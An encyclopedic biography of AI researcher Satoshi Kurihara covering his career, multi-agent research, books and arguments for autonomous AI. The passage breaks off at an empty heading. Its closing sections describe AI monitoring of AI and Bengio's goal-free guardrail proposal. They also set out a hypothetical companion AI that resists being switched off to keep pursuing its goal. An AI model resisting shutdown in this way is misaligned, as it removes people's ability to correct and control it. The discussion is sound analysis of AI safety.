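# Satoshi Kurihara: career, research, books and presidency of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence

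## Career from NTT's laboratories to Keio University

Satoshi Kurihara (栗原聡) is a Japanese artificial intelligence researcher and a professor at Keio University, a private university in Tokyo. He studies systems in which many programs or machines act on their own and produce a joint result, and he argues in books and essays that AI should grow from a tool into an independent partner of people. He was the 20th president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). According to JSAI, his term began on 28 June 2024, and its current president is Yoichi Motomura of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Keio University's *人とAIとの共生社会実現を目指して*, the website of a research centre Kurihara directs, lists his 2023 appearances on television programmes about ChatGPT and about a project to make a new episode of Osamu Tezuka's manga *Black Jack* with generative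 AI.

JSAI, Japan's learned society for AI researchers, publishes journals, holds an annual conference and runs special interest groups. *Articles of Incorporation of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence* dates the society's founding to July 1986 and describes AI at that time as a new science that crossed several branches of engineering, from information processing to control systems. JSAI (2026) counted 6,085 members on 31 March 2026, 476 more than a year earlier.

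Much of Kurihara's work concerns multi-agent systems. An agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and decides what to do. In a multi-agent system, the outcome depends on how many agents interact, as in a town where each traffic signal sets its own timing by watching the signals nearby. Swarm intelligence is the useful group behaviour that can arise even when the individuals are very simple. For example, each ant follows a few local rules about scent, yet the colony finds a short route to food that no single ant has planned. Kurihara's entry in Keio University's researcher database, *Kurihara, Satoshi*, lists swarm intelligence first among his keywords, along with complex network science (the study of large webs of links, such as friendships or roads), emergent systems, and ambient computing, in which unnoticed sensors and computers in a room respond to the people there.

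In his argument about the future of AI, Kurihara distinguishes tool AI (道具型AI), which acts only when a person uses it for a set purpose, from autonomous AI (自律型AI), which decides what a situation requires and acts without being told. He wants people and autonomous AI to live and work side by side, a relation he calls symbiosis (共生). His centre at Keio University describes the goal on its website as an AI that people can trust as a daily companion and that acts on its own initiative with their wishes in mind. The centre also hopes such AI will provide extra labour for Japan, which has many old people and few children. In 2019 Kurihara published a book about lethal autonomous weapons, or killer robots, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

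### Posts since 1992

Kurihara has had four main employers. The dates below come from Keio University's *Career*, the full list of posts in the same researcher database.

| Period | Employer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| April 1992 – September 2004 | NTT: Basic Research Laboratories, later Network Innovation Laboratories | Researcher |
| October 2004 – March 2013 | Osaka University | Associate professor |
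| April 2013 – March 2018 | University of Electro-Communications | Professor |
| Since April 2018 | Keio University | Professor |

Kurihara began his career at Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT), Japan's dominant telephone company. He worked first at its Basic Research Laboratories, which pursue long-term science, and later at its Network Innovation Laboratories (未来ねっと研究所), whose work is closer to the company's main business. Keio University lists both laboratories under a single date range, so the year he moved between them is unclear. He spent twelve and a half years at the two laboratories, longer than he has yet spent at any university.

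When he moved to Osaka University, a national university, Kurihara took a joint post in its Institute of Scientific and Industrial Research (産業科学研究所) and its Graduate School of Information Science and Technology, which trains master's and doctoral students. His job now included teaching and applying for public research funding. His record in the research-grant database of the National Institute of Informatics (NII), *KURIHARA Satoshi*, begins in 2007 with his Osaka affiliation.

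At Osaka he also started to help run Japanese computing societies. From April 2011 to March 2013 he chaired the group on AI and knowledge processing at the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers and sat on the board of the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology. He chaired the intelligent systems group at the Information Processing Society of Japan from April 2012 to March 2016, continuing after he moved to his next job.

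Kurihara's next job was as a full professor at the University of Electro-Communications, a national university in western Tokyo that specialises in engineering and information science. In April 2014 he became principal investigator of a three-year Grant-in-Aid for Scientific Research (A), one of the larger classes of state research grant. In July 2016 he also took on the directorship of the university's AI research centre, his first such post, which he held until he left the university.

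In April 2018 Kurihara returned at the same rank to Keio University, which had awarded his doctorate. His previous post was in a graduate school, but Keio's Faculty of Science and Technology also teaches undergraduates. He belongs to its Department of Industrial and Systems Engineering (管理工学科), a discipline that deals with how organisations plan and manage complicated work. Not all his colleagues there are computer scientists. Nobuo Matsubayashi, for example, works on applied game theory and business economics, according to Keio University's *Faculty*. In 2025 Kurihara's courses included software engineering, programming languages, and science, technology and society. The Kurihara Lab, Keio University, gives 2018 as its starting year, and he has also directed the centre for human-AI symbiosis since April 2021.

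He kept ties with his former employers. Keio University lists him as an invited professor at Osaka's Institute of Scientific and Industrial Research and as a specially appointed professor at the AI centre he used to direct, but gives no dates for either title. In Japan, such titles usually involve a limited role alongside a main job elsewhere.

Researchers normally supply lists like Keio's themselves, so an outside check on these dates is useful. NII's grant database provides one for most of the university years. It lists Kurihara at Osaka from 2007 to 2012, at both Osaka and the University of Electro-Communications in 2013, and at Keio from 2019. It also lists him at the University of Electro-Communications until 2019, a year after he had left, probably because NII takes past affiliations from the records of funded projects, which can lag behind a change of job. For 2013 and 2015 it places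 him in that university's Graduate School of Information Systems, whereas Keio puts all five of his years there under the Graduate School of Informatics and Engineering. Neither difference affects the order of the posts. The database provides no check on the NTT years, so those dates rest on Keio's list alone.

### A doctorate eight years into the job

Short profiles of Kurihara tend to list his education before his jobs, which wrongly suggests that he earned his doctorate before joining NTT. For example, the biographical note in OMRON's *The Future beyond the AI Society*, an interview with Kurihara and another researcher, states that he completed his studies at Keio's Graduate School of Science and Technology "with a PhD in Engineering", then lists NTT, Osaka and the University of Electro-Communications.

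Keio University dates Kurihara's doctorate in engineering to March 2000, when he had been at NTT for almost exactly eight years, and labels it "Dissertation".

That word refers to one of two ways to earn a doctorate in Japan. On the more familiar route, a student enrols in a doctoral course, normally for three years after a master's degree, and writes a thesis. For a doctorate by dissertation (論文博士), the candidate submits a finished thesis without enrolling, and the university examines it and tests whether his learning matches that of someone who has taken the course. This route has long suited people in company laboratories, who can build a thesis from their published research while drawing a salary. Both routes lead to the same title, which is one reason a short biography can easily confuse them.

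Kurihara's thesis dealt with planning and learning for machines that must choose actions flexibly in complex, changing surroundings. It most likely grew out of his research at NTT, since he had worked there from April 1992 until he received the doctorate. He did his first eight years of professional research without a doctorate and had held one for four and a half years when he moved to Osaka.

His earlier education is harder to establish. Keio University's database lists only his doctorate. OMRON's remark about the graduate school would make sense if he had taken a master's degree there before April 1992 (Japanese companies take on new graduates in April). An English version of his biography could then have combined the master's course with the later doctorate. This is a guess from the wording, and it doesn't establish where he took his first degree.

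### Roles outside the university

Kurihara is research supervisor of one area of PRESTO (さきがけ), a programme that supports young researchers with independent projects. The programme is run by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a government body that funds science. This role gives him more influence over other people's research than any of his other outside roles. According to JST's programme brochure, *さきがけ*, the supervisor designs the area's policy, calls for proposals in several rounds and chooses about 30 to 40 of them, aiming for a varied group of people who will learn from one another. Each project receives about 40 million yen in total, so an area of that size distributes about 1.2 to 1.6 billion yen.

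JST's *Co-Creation of the Transformation Platform Technology for Human and Society* shortens the official name of Kurihara's area to "Social Transformation Platform". Researchers in the area use computer simulations of societies to help with policy. JST gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when forecasts of infections informed government decisions but researchers still struggled to include wider consequences in simulations, such as the economic cost of holding infections down. JST attributes this difficulty to unused information about how individuals, communities and whole societies behave. Researchers in the area try to extract patterns of behaviour from such data and build them into simulations, including multi-agent ones, that compare possible policies. They also study whether the public would accept the resulting policies, and use the findings to revise the models. The topics include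 disasters, epidemics, inequality and the healthy use of social media.

This is close to Kurihara's own specialism, but JST also wants the humanities and social sciences to share the work with engineering. Several of the area's ten advisers come from outside computing. Motomura, who later succeeded Kurihara as president of JSAI, is another of the ten.

Kurihara still holds this post in late 2026. JST's *文理融合による人と社会の変革基盤技術の共創* (2023), a database entry last updated on 26 March 2026, lists him as supervisor of the research area, which runs from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2027. The work should therefore continue until March 2028, when Japan's fiscal 2027 ends. The final call for proposals closed on 28 May 2024, so his remaining task is to guide the projects he selected.

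He also belongs to a study group on information and communications law at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The head of the ministry's policy research institute has convened the group since January 2017. Under its terms of reference, *情報通信法学研究会 開催要綱*, members examine Japanese and foreign statutes, court decisions and legal scholarship on subjects such as broadcasting, personal data and the secrecy of communications.

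Members of this group present papers and discuss them freely, without aiming to reach conclusions. They express their own opinions, not the ministry's. The discussions are meant to benefit policy later and indirectly, through a better understanding of the law.

Kurihara is one of seven members of the Information and Communications Law Study Group whose specialism is not law, out of the 53 people, including the chair and an adviser, listed in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *令和８年度 情報通信法学研究会 分科会構成* (2026). The group has three subcommittees, on communications law, media law and AI, and the AI subcommittee is by far the largest, with 49 people. Kurihara sits on one of the three. The list dates from July 2026, so this membership is also current.

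OMRON, a Japanese automation and electronics maker, describes Kurihara as an outside director of OMRON SINIC X, a research company in its group. An outside director sits on a company's board to advise and oversee its managers, but does not manage the business. According to OMRON SINIC X's *近未来をつくる会社*, the company started in 2018 in the Hongo district of Tokyo. Its researchers work on robotics, computer vision, machine learning and human-computer interaction. They imagine society in the near future and work backwards to the technology it would need, a practice the company traces to OMRON's founder, Kazuma Tateishi.

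OMRON's biographical note also lists Kurihara as president of JSAI, so it dates from after June 2024 and before his successor took over. It is uncertain whether he is still on the board in late 2026.

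## Research on interacting agents and the centres he has led

Kurihara's doctoral thesis dealt with the problem that, in a changing world, a machine's plan can go out of date while the machine is carrying it out. For example, a robot delivering a parcel across a building may find that someone has just closed a fire door on its route. It could stop and plan a new route, but that takes time, and by then someone may have closed another door. It could instead follow a simple rule such as "turn away from obstacles", which is quick but ignores the destination, so the robot may circle the same corridor forever. The thesis title recorded by Keio University refers to "flexible" choice of action, which here means planning when there is time and reacting otherwise.

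At NTT, Kurihara had already worked on a planner of this kind with his colleagues Shigemi Aoyagi and Rikio Onai. They divided the control of a robot among three kinds of agent. Behaviour agents control simple actions, planning agents work out how to reach the robot's goals, and a behaviour selection agent mediates between them. The robot's overall plan emerges from the interactions of all three. The team tested the method in simulation and then built a vision system as the first stage of a physical robot. *Proposal and Evaluation of Multi-Agent Real-time Reactive Planning* (Kurihara, Aoyagi and Onai, 1998) presented the method in a Japanese software journal. The paper gives Kurihara's address as NTT's Optical Network System Laboratories, a third NTT laboratory that is missing from Keio's list of his posts.

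He was still working on the problem more than twenty years later. Shimokawa, Yoshida and Kurihara pointed out in *Proposition of Agent behavior selection framework in dynamic and complex environments* (2021) that most multi-agent planners still needed people to decide how to link the agents and how the agents should cooperate. Kobayashi, Yoshida and colleagues proposed a planner that could also interact with users and pursue several goals in *Proposal for Multi-Agent Planning that Enables User Interaction and Reactive Action Selection* (2022). Keio's list of Kurihara's papers ends in March 2021, so it is a poor guide to his group's current research.

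### False rumours on Twitter

The agents in the NTT planner are parts of one robot, whereas each agent in Kurihara's research on rumours represents a person, and the aim is to explain how a crowd behaves.

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, people in Japan used Twitter to check on relatives and find out about water and power supplies, but false rumours also spread there. Okada, Ikeda and colleagues (2014), in *SIR-Extended Information Diffusion Model of False Rumor and its Prevention Strategy*, adapted a standard epidemic model in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Their model gave every user the same chance of passing a rumour on. Ikeda, Sakaki and colleagues (2016), in *Proposal of AIDM*, replaced it with an agent-based model that had three new features: users differ from one another, information reaches them by many routes, and a user who has already posted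 can return to an earlier state and post again.

This version could reproduce a rumour that rose and fell once, but not one that came in several waves. *Proposal of information diffusion model focusing on word-of-mouth propagation* (Ikeda, Sakaki and colleagues, 2017) therefore added people's daily routines to the model and let many users start the same rumour independently. Ikeda and colleagues published a journal version in March 2018.

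In the 2017 model, each user has a motivation to tweet, M, which the program updates when the user receives the rumour:

M(t) = M(t − 1) · e^(−λ(t − F)) + i · s · Σa

The first term is the user's earlier motivation, which fades with the time since the user first received the rumour (F), at a forgetting rate λ of 1/8. The second term is the effect of new posts. It multiplies the user's interest in the topic (i) by the user's sensitivity (s), both random numbers between 0 and 1, and by the combined influence (a) of the people the posts came from. Influence is a user's PageRank, a score that is high for users followed by other well-connected users. Once M passes a threshold, the user posts and all their followers receive the rumour. Corrections spread the same way.

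Each step of the simulation represents 15 minutes. The share of users who read Twitter in a given step follows real posting habits, ranging from 1.34% at 5 a.m. to 7.78% at 10 p.m.

The main test used a rumour that people in western Japan should save electricity so that power companies could send it east. The companies did send power east, but the two regions' grids run at different frequencies, which limits how much can be transferred, so no special saving was necessary. Ikeda and colleagues collected 15,373 tweets that spread the rumour and 29,819 that corrected it. They ran the model 5,000 times on an artificial network of 100,000 users and kept the run that best matched the curves from the real tweets. Its average distance from those curves was 0.00295, against 0.0143 for the older model. Because they kept only the best run, the result shows that the model can produce such a pattern but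 does not establish that it usually does.

The model also overestimated how many people spread the rumour in two different waves. Between 7% and 17% of spreaders did so in the simulation, compared with between 1% and 2% in the real data. This was still an improvement on the older model, which had produced no such people. Ikeda and colleagues attribute the excess to their network, which was far smaller than Twitter.

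They then used the model to test who should post a correction when an official denial appears. Against a baseline of a random user with at least 100 followers, they compared three choices: the person who started the rumour, a "hub" user with at least 2,000 followers, and the user with the most followers among those who had posted the rumour. They tried this on the electricity rumour and on a simpler one about toxic rain from a fire at a Cosmo Oil refinery.

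On average over 100 runs, all three choices produced more corrections than the random user. For the refinery rumour, both well-followed users did better than the person who started it. For the electricity rumour, the most-followed person who had posted it did slightly better than the hub. An authority could try this without persuading the public to install anything, as an earlier proposed rumour-warning service would have required. But the experiment assumes that the chosen person agrees to help, and it counts people who sent corrections, not people who stopped believing or repeating the rumour.

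### Traffic lights without a control centre

The rumour model describes how a crowd behaves, whereas in Kurihara's traffic research his group could design the agents and choose the rules they follow.

In MODERATO, Japan's computerised traffic-signal system, road sensors send data to a control centre, which picks signal timings from a set that engineers have worked out in advance by simulation. Kurihara's group at Osaka University, working with researchers from Sumitomo Electric Industries, instead put an agent at every junction to set its own timings based on nearby conditions.

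The first decision for each agent is the "split", the share of each signal cycle that a direction gets as green time. Konaka, Shirai and colleagues (2010), in *Proporsal of dynamic traffic light control system using automatic dispersion control*, treated the two directions as springs pushing against each other. If L is the length of the cycle, K the stiffness of the springs and D the number of cars arriving from east and west minus the number from north and south, then the east–west share is

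(KL + D) / 2KL

With equal traffic, D is zero and each direction gets half the green time. If KL is 50 and 20 more cars arrive from east and west than from north and south, the east-west share rises to 70%. The program keeps every share between 10% and 90% so no direction is shut off completely. Each agent also estimates whether the cars it is about to release will fit through the next junction. If they won't, it shortens their green time.

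Konaka and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ten-by-ten grid of junctions. After 40,000 steps, the roads held about 30% fewer cars than under another decentralised method. That other method could only divide green time 2:1 or 1:2, which probably explains much of the difference. In a separate test, looking ahead to the next junction improved the flow by about 15%.

This version left out the "offset", the delay between green lights at neighbouring junctions. With the right offset, a driver at a steady speed meets one green light after another, which engineers call a green wave. Existing systems fix in advance which junctions form a wave. Shirai, Konaka and colleagues (2011), in *Distributed and Real-time Traffic Light Control System using Multi Agent Model*, let the junctions form these groups themselves:

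1. A junction whose incoming traffic exceeds 60% of its capacity becomes the origin of a wave.
2. It proposes an offset to each neighbour that shares a busy road with it. When traffic is much heavier in one direction, the offset is the time a car takes to drive between the two junctions in that direction.
3. A neighbour that belongs to no group accepts if it is close to the start or end of its own cycle. One that already follows another origin switches only if the new origin is busier, or equally busy and farther away.
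4. Each junction that accepts passes the proposal on to its own neighbours.

Shirai and colleagues changed the traffic pattern every 10,000 steps and averaged five runs. The table shows the mean number of cars waiting at red lights.

| Timing between junctions | Older spring model | Spring model of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| All lights change together | 595 | 533 |
| Junctions form green waves | 512 | 427 |

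Together, the two improvements reduced the number of waiting cars by 28%, with the green waves contributing more than the new spring model. But the comparison was with having every light change at once, which is easy to beat. Shirai and colleagues had not yet compared their system with MODERATO, and they noted that putting a sensor and an agent at every junction could be expensive.

By 2022, signals that coordinated in this general way were on real roads, and saving money had become one reason to use them. JST's *Establishing a Lightweight Traffic Control System* (2022) describes a trial at 12 junctions in Shizuoka Prefecture that began on 24 March that year. AI units estimated traffic from radar and vehicle location data, set the signals and exchanged information with neighbouring junctions. The organisers were the UTMS Society of Japan and NEDO, a government agency that funds industrial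 research. Before the results were available, they forecast that average travel times would fall by 15–20%.

Kurihara's part in the trial is uncertain. Keio University lists him as a co-investigator in a project on AI traffic signals from August 2018 to March 2023, under the same NEDO programme, but JST's article does not mention him or Keio.

Shirai and colleagues also thought that junctions that still worked could keep directing traffic after a disaster cut the links between them. They did not test this, but Kurihara has since pursued a similar idea outside traffic. From 2016 to 2023 he was a co-investigator in two successive projects to keep disaster information moving when the internet fails. The plan for the second was to have local devices process data together without relying on central infrastructure.

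### Plots for the manga "Paidon"

After moving to Keio University, Kurihara also worked on software to help people write stories. His group and the company Edgeworks developed the Automatic Scenario Building System. Kawano, Utsunomiya and colleagues describe in *物語生成のためのシナリオライター個性抽出に関する試み* how it generates a plot, the outline that a scriptwriter produces before the full script. The system uses a sequence of 13 phases, which its underlying theory holds are common to every story. That theory draws on the folklorist Vladimir Propp, who looked for a common structure in stories, and on Syd Field's advice about the structure of successful films.

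A common structure helps a program produce something that looks like a story, but it cannot explain why two writers' versions of the same story differ, so Kawano and colleagues also tried to extract a scriptwriter's individual style. Kurihara and his co-inventors applied for a patent on a plot generator in June 2018.

This research led to TEZUKA2020, a project to create a new manga in the style of Osamu Tezuka, who died in 1989. According to Google Arts & Culture's *The Philosophy Behind the Latest Osamu Tezuka x AI Project*, data scientists worked with a manga production company. The result, "Paidon" (ぱいどん, or "Phaedo" in English), appeared in the weekly magazine *Morning* on 27 February 2020.

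The software produced plots and a large number of character designs. People chose among the designs and developed the plots into a story. Kioxia, the memory-chip maker behind the project, calls the software's contribution the "seeds of the plot" in *What is science, the future, and freedom?* (2020). An article from Keio University uses the same image and explains that the designs were numerous and varied because they might give people ideas they would not otherwise have had.

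The Keio article concludes that the software considerably strengthened the imagination of the people devising the story, but says the result was still rough. This is the participants' own impression; nobody compared their work with what they would have written unaided. Kioxia was more cautious in *What potential did world's first manga created in collaboration* (2020), saying that AI would take time to come close to human creativity. "Paidon" is therefore evidence that a program could supply usable raw material for a manga in 2020, but not that it could write one.

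In June 2021 JSAI gave the project its Field Innovation Award (現場イノベーション賞) for 2020. The ten recipients included Kurihara, his co-author Yoji Kawano, Ryohei Orihara of Kioxia and the artist's son, Makoto Tezuka.

The project also raised an ethical question, because it used a dead artist's work to make something he had never approved. At its 2020 conference, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence held a session on using AI works to "revive" people, with Tezuka and the singer Hibari Misora as examples.

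Kurihara then led a NEDO project, from August 2020 to March 2022, to build an interactive tool for writing stories. Its stated goals, which went further than those of "Paidon", were to help professionals find stranger and more varied stories and eventually to let the public produce finished works with little effort. In 2023 he returned to Tezuka's work with the *Black Jack* project.

### The research centres

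The first centre Kurihara led was the Artificial Intelligence eXploration Research Center (人工知能先端研究センター), or AIX, at the University of Electro-Communications. He directed it for 21 months. The 2017 rumour report dates from this period, but it lists only the university as his affiliation, so it is unclear whether AIX was involved. In August 2021, after he had left, he gave an invited lecture at an AIX seminar that encouraged people to write fiction with AI and enter it for the Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Award, a literary prize.

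The programme of his centre at Keio University (共生知能創発社会研究センター), "Humanity 2.0", is a response to Society 5.0, the Japanese government's plan to gather huge amounts of data about the physical world and have AI process it to make society more efficient. On the centre's website, Keio University endorses that plan but warns that society is only the result of what individual people do, so planners who concentrate on society may lose sight of the people. It gives the example of social media, which brought people together but also led to echo chambers and fake news. In Humanity 2.0, AI would adapt to each person and earn that person's trust, and a better society would emerge from many such relationships, just as the behaviour of a multi-agent system emerges from the interactions of its agents.

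The centre envisions AI that would understand people's intentions, sense the mood of a situation and cope with unfamiliar circumstances. In a research overview for Keio University, Kurihara writes that such AI needs an autonomous, general architecture that combines bottom-up and top-down approaches. His NTT planner was a small example, combining quick reactions with deliberate plans.

The centre brings together researchers from science and technology, economics, medicine, environment and information studies, and law. State projects usually have a set theme, which makes it hard to use them for ambitious long-term research. The centre therefore wants companies to provide money and staff, turn the results into products and return some of the profit to basic research. Its website lists no participating companies or profits.

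The centre's website mostly documents meetings. The centre held 20 sessions of a study group, the Kyōchi-juku (共知塾), between May 2022 and February 2024. It supported a workshop on artificial general intelligence in November 2022, helped to host the international conference ICRES in 2024, and co-hosted JSAI's joint meetings of special interest groups in 2024 and December 2025. The website does not present any AI system with the abilities that Humanity 2.0 requires.

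## Books and the case for autonomous AI

Kurihara has argued for autonomous AI mainly in short essays. His books for general readers deal more with its dangers, the limits of existing AI and the problems society must settle before it can trust such machines.

Asahi Shimbun Publications published *AI Weapons and Future Society: The Truth about Killer Robots* (AI兵器と未来社会) in September 2019. Its main claim is that AI will very soon be able to kill people. According to the summary in the National Diet Library's catalogue, the book describes the current state of AI weapons, traces the development of intelligence and discusses what science and technology should be like.

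Kurihara was one of seven editors of the third edition of *AI事典*, an encyclopaedia of AI published in December 2019 with more than 100 contributors. According to Keio University, the contributors wrote from their own points of view and covered disputed subjects such as artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. In March 2020 he wrote the commentary for the Japanese edition of *How Smart Machines Think*, a book on how AI works by Sean Gerrish, a former engineering manager at Google.

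KADOKAWA published *What AI Cannot Do* (AIにはできない) in November 2024, when many people were discussing ChatGPT and similar programs as an all-powerful threat. Kurihara mainly argues that the AI of the time was no such threat. The National Diet Library lists chapters on what generative AI can and cannot do, whether it will lift the economy, and whether people will use AI or AI will use them.

In January 2026, KADOKAWA also published *AI Ethics: Can We Build a Relationship of Trust with Humans?* (AIの倫理), which Kurihara edited. Its contributors ask, for example, who is responsible when a self-driving car has an accident. The National Diet Library lists chapters on shared data and the legal pitfalls of generative AI, among others. In *AI Ethics*, a piece introducing the book in Keio's magazine that April, Kurihara (2026) writes that 12 researchers took part and that their chapters state problems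 for readers to think through. He calls the book a starting point. Its only overall argument is that people who use AI need to know about these problems as much as those who build it.

### Fears about AI

Kurihara set out his position most fully in March 2021, in *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生*, an essay on fears about AI for a journal of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. He blamed some of the fear on the name "artificial intelligence". He argued that engineers who build an artificial satellite know what a satellite is, but intelligence has no agreed specification, so people rely on what they have seen in films. He wrote that the AI of 2021 was still an extension of the pocket calculator.

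This view shapes his answer on jobs. If AI is a tool, the people who use it are taking work from other people. He thinks AI should do the tasks that suit it, as robots do on car assembly lines, though he grants that sudden change causes unrest and that society must deal with it.

He also traces bias in AI back to people. An AI that learns from examples learns the prejudices in them, which can come from the people who label the examples or from those who wrote the texts and took the photographs. Developers may be able to correct bias in the labels, but bias in the texts and photographs themselves is much harder to remove. Even a slight bias in each item becomes visible once a system has learned from a huge number of them. Kurihara doubts that anyone could remove bias completely, because standards of fairness differ between countries and periods.

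His treatment of AI that imitates the dead is less convincing. At the end of 2019 the broadcaster NHK showed a computer-generated Hibari Misora singing on its New Year's Eve programme, and many viewers disliked it. Kurihara attributes this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a figure that looks almost but not quite human. He thought the voice was perfect but the picture was a problem, and he felt no such unease at an American re-creation of Salvador Dalí. The uncanny valley may explain the viewers' reaction, but it doesn't answer the objection that Misora never agreed to perform, which a better likeness would, if anything, strengthen.

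Kurihara is less reassuring about weapons. He calls war an outrage, says killing by machine is worse, and notes that several countries were already developing such weapons.

### Who holds the goal

Kurihara distinguishes tool AI from autonomous AI by who holds the goal. A washing machine is called automatic rather than autonomous because the manufacturer has the goal of clean clothes, and the machine contains only the steps for washing them. An autonomous machine would hold the goal itself and choose actions to suit the situation, though the goal could still come from people.

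Kurihara's model for autonomous AI is the living creature, whose goal is to stay alive. An insect pursues that goal with inborn rules that link each sensation to a response, so he regards it as close to an automatic machine. People have the same goal, although they rarely think about it when they eat because they are hungry or do homework to avoid a scolding. Unlike insects, they can learn new actions and change how they respond. Kurihara suggests reserving the word "autonomous" for systems with this ability. In 2021 he classed the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, as automatic, although they may look as if they have wills of their own.

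Kurihara thinks AI must be autonomous to live in symbiosis with people, because no one can predict everything that will happen where people live. An AI that relies on past data copes badly when circumstances change. To live with people, an AI must be able to work out a response on the spot and combine that with what it has learned. He expects AI with general abilities to come from this combination.

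A tool also depends on its user's skill. Kurihara's essay *人と AIとの共生創発がもたらす Humanity2.0*, written for OMRON's technical journal after his Keio centre opened in April 2021, presents autonomous AI as a way past this barrier. For example, a tool can help an old man who lives alone and has begun to skip meals only if he realises that something is wrong and knows what to ask. An autonomous companion could notice the change and raise the subject. This is the strongest part of Kurihara's case, since the people who most need help are often the least able to ask for it.

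The 2021 essay describes the same change as a shift from services started by the person to services started by the system. In earlier ideas of ubiquitous computing, a service responds when the person acts. In ambient computing, the system monitors the person, predicts what they will want and provides it at the right moment. Kurihara remarks that people who receive this unseen help will wrongly believe they have become more capable. He hopes that more autonomous AI will actually increase their abilities, above all their creativity. He argues that efficiency alone never produces anything new.

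His evidence on creativity comes from the manga "Paidon". Its team found the software's coherent plots monotonous and got more ideas from a jumble that included a philosopher, an actor, Greece and the Tokyo district of Hibiya. This is a good argument for using AI in creative work, but it does little to show that the AI must be autonomous. People ran the plot generator for their own purpose, which makes it a tool by Kurihara's definition.

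### Companions and weapons

Kurihara disagrees that tool AI is safer than autonomous AI, and his example is the flash crash, a sudden collapse in share prices. Suppose that nearly every trading program sells when prices fall quickly, and that a few also sell when words such as "terrorism" flood Twitter. A burst of alarming posts makes those few sell, which pushes prices down and makes the rest sell. Every program has done what its designer intended, but no designer could have foreseen the result because each firm keeps its program secret.

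The same thing could happen with weapons that work in groups, even if each one functions perfectly and a person pulls the trigger. Kurihara pointed to a Chinese state company's demonstration in May 2018, in which 119 drones gathered, scattered and surrounded a target. He wrote that drones that coordinate among themselves make a better weapon than remote-controlled ones because they do not depend on a radio link that may fail. But if they behave unexpectedly, the damage will be far worse than a fall in share prices.

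In 2019 Kurihara classified weapons by how autonomous they are. He returned to this scheme on 27 September 2025 at a meeting on security and trade. CISTEC's programme, *第 40 回研究大会* (2025), lists him in a session on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The table gives the main types from his slides, *SFと現実の境界を越えるAIロボット* (2025).

| Type | What the weapon does | Kurihara's example or comment |
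|---|---|---|
| A | A person operates it directly and pulls the trigger | Pistol |
| B | A person pulls the trigger, but much of what follows is automatic | Tomahawk missile |
| C | It follows programmed steps, including pulling the trigger | "Roomba type" |
| D | Several type C weapons work together | Risk of a flash crash |
| E | It receives a goal and decides its own actions | "Terminator type" |
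| F | Several type E weapons work together | |
| G | It receives a very broad goal and sets its own narrower goals | Leads towards superintelligence |

Beside type E, Kurihara notes that AI that lives with people also belongs at this level. He therefore hopes for and fears the same kind of machine. These views are consistent because he objects to what the weapon does and sees autonomy itself as an ability that people can use for good or bad. But a laboratory that built a companion able to pursue a goal in an unfamiliar house would also have solved much of the weapon maker's problem.

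Kurihara recognises this, and says in the same slides that merely being aware of dual use changes nothing. He wants academics to plan their research with military uses specifically in mind and to talk to the people concerned.

He has also become more pessimistic about keeping people in control. In 2021 he described the effort to stop machines from killing as a test of human wisdom. By 2025 he expected armies to eventually let AI decide when to fire. He argued that if an enemy lets AI decide, the response must be immediate, and people are slower and make more mistakes. He also argued that strict rules would make a weapon less adaptable, so the side with looser rules would have the advantage. People would then give only general orders, although he insists that the AI must explain its decisions to them.

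This is mostly a forecast, but it includes some advice. In his slides, Kurihara recommends in principle using AI for military judgement, because others will, but warns that existing systems invent facts and that attackers can manipulate them. In April 2026 he wrote that before Russia invaded Ukraine there had been moves at the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but that armies had since used them and the world had seen their advantages.

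### The case for AI without goals

Some researchers would rather not build type E machines for any purpose. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and has no goals to pursue in it. Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. The proposal responds to companies building autonomous agents, not to Kurihara.

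One part of a Scientist AI would produce theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Users could stop the system from steering events through its forecasts by asking what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist. A prediction about an election, for example, could then leave out its own effect on voters. Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the system in research, including research on safer AI. They also want it to act as a guardrail for autonomous agents, estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the risk was higher than people had agreed to accept.

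Bengio and colleagues accept that many human tasks require pursuing goals, so they do not dispute that the kind of companion Kurihara describes would need autonomy. They disagree with him about whether people can safely give a machine a goal and let it choose the means. Kurihara treats this as a difficult engineering problem that researchers should work on, while Bengio and colleagues think that no one yet knows how to do this safely and that the possible harm is too great to find out by trying.

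Kurihara's main safeguard is that an autonomous AI must never rewrite its goal. He listed this among the unsolved problems in 2021 and 2025. Even if the safeguard worked, it would not meet the objection, because a fixed goal can still be a bad one. Bengio and colleagues point out that people cannot write down everything they would find unacceptable, and that a system may behave well in training but have learned a different goal from the one intended. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to keep itself running and gain power. A companion with the fixed goal of keeping an old man healthy might resist being switched off, since it could not look after him afterwards.

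This is harder to dismiss because Kurihara himself makes a comparison with living creatures. He describes people as systems that do countless different things to survive, and Bengio and colleagues warn that even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation would be dangerous in a machine with superhuman abilities.

His essays contain partial answers. One is the flash crash, which shows that machines can cause disasters without goals of their own. However, trading programs buy and sell, whereas a Scientist AI would only answer questions, so the example is a stronger objection to automatic action than to Bengio's proposal.

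His suggestion that AI should monitor AI is a better answer. Kurihara finds it odd that people talk as if only AI were hard to understand and control, when no engineer can follow all the code in a modern operating system. He concludes that machines will have to do the checking and that people will have less and less room to intervene. This is close to the guardrail, but he does not explain why anyone should trust the monitor. Bengio and colleagues do explain this, proposing a monitor that has no goals and is trained to explain human behaviour rather than imitate it.

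The two proposals could therefore work together, with a Scientist AI checking what an autonomous companion does. Bengio and colleagues allow for this if society insists on building agents, and Kurihara's 2021 essay does not rule it out. The arrangement would still depend on a guardrail that was only a research plan in 2025.

### Claims about what AI cannot do

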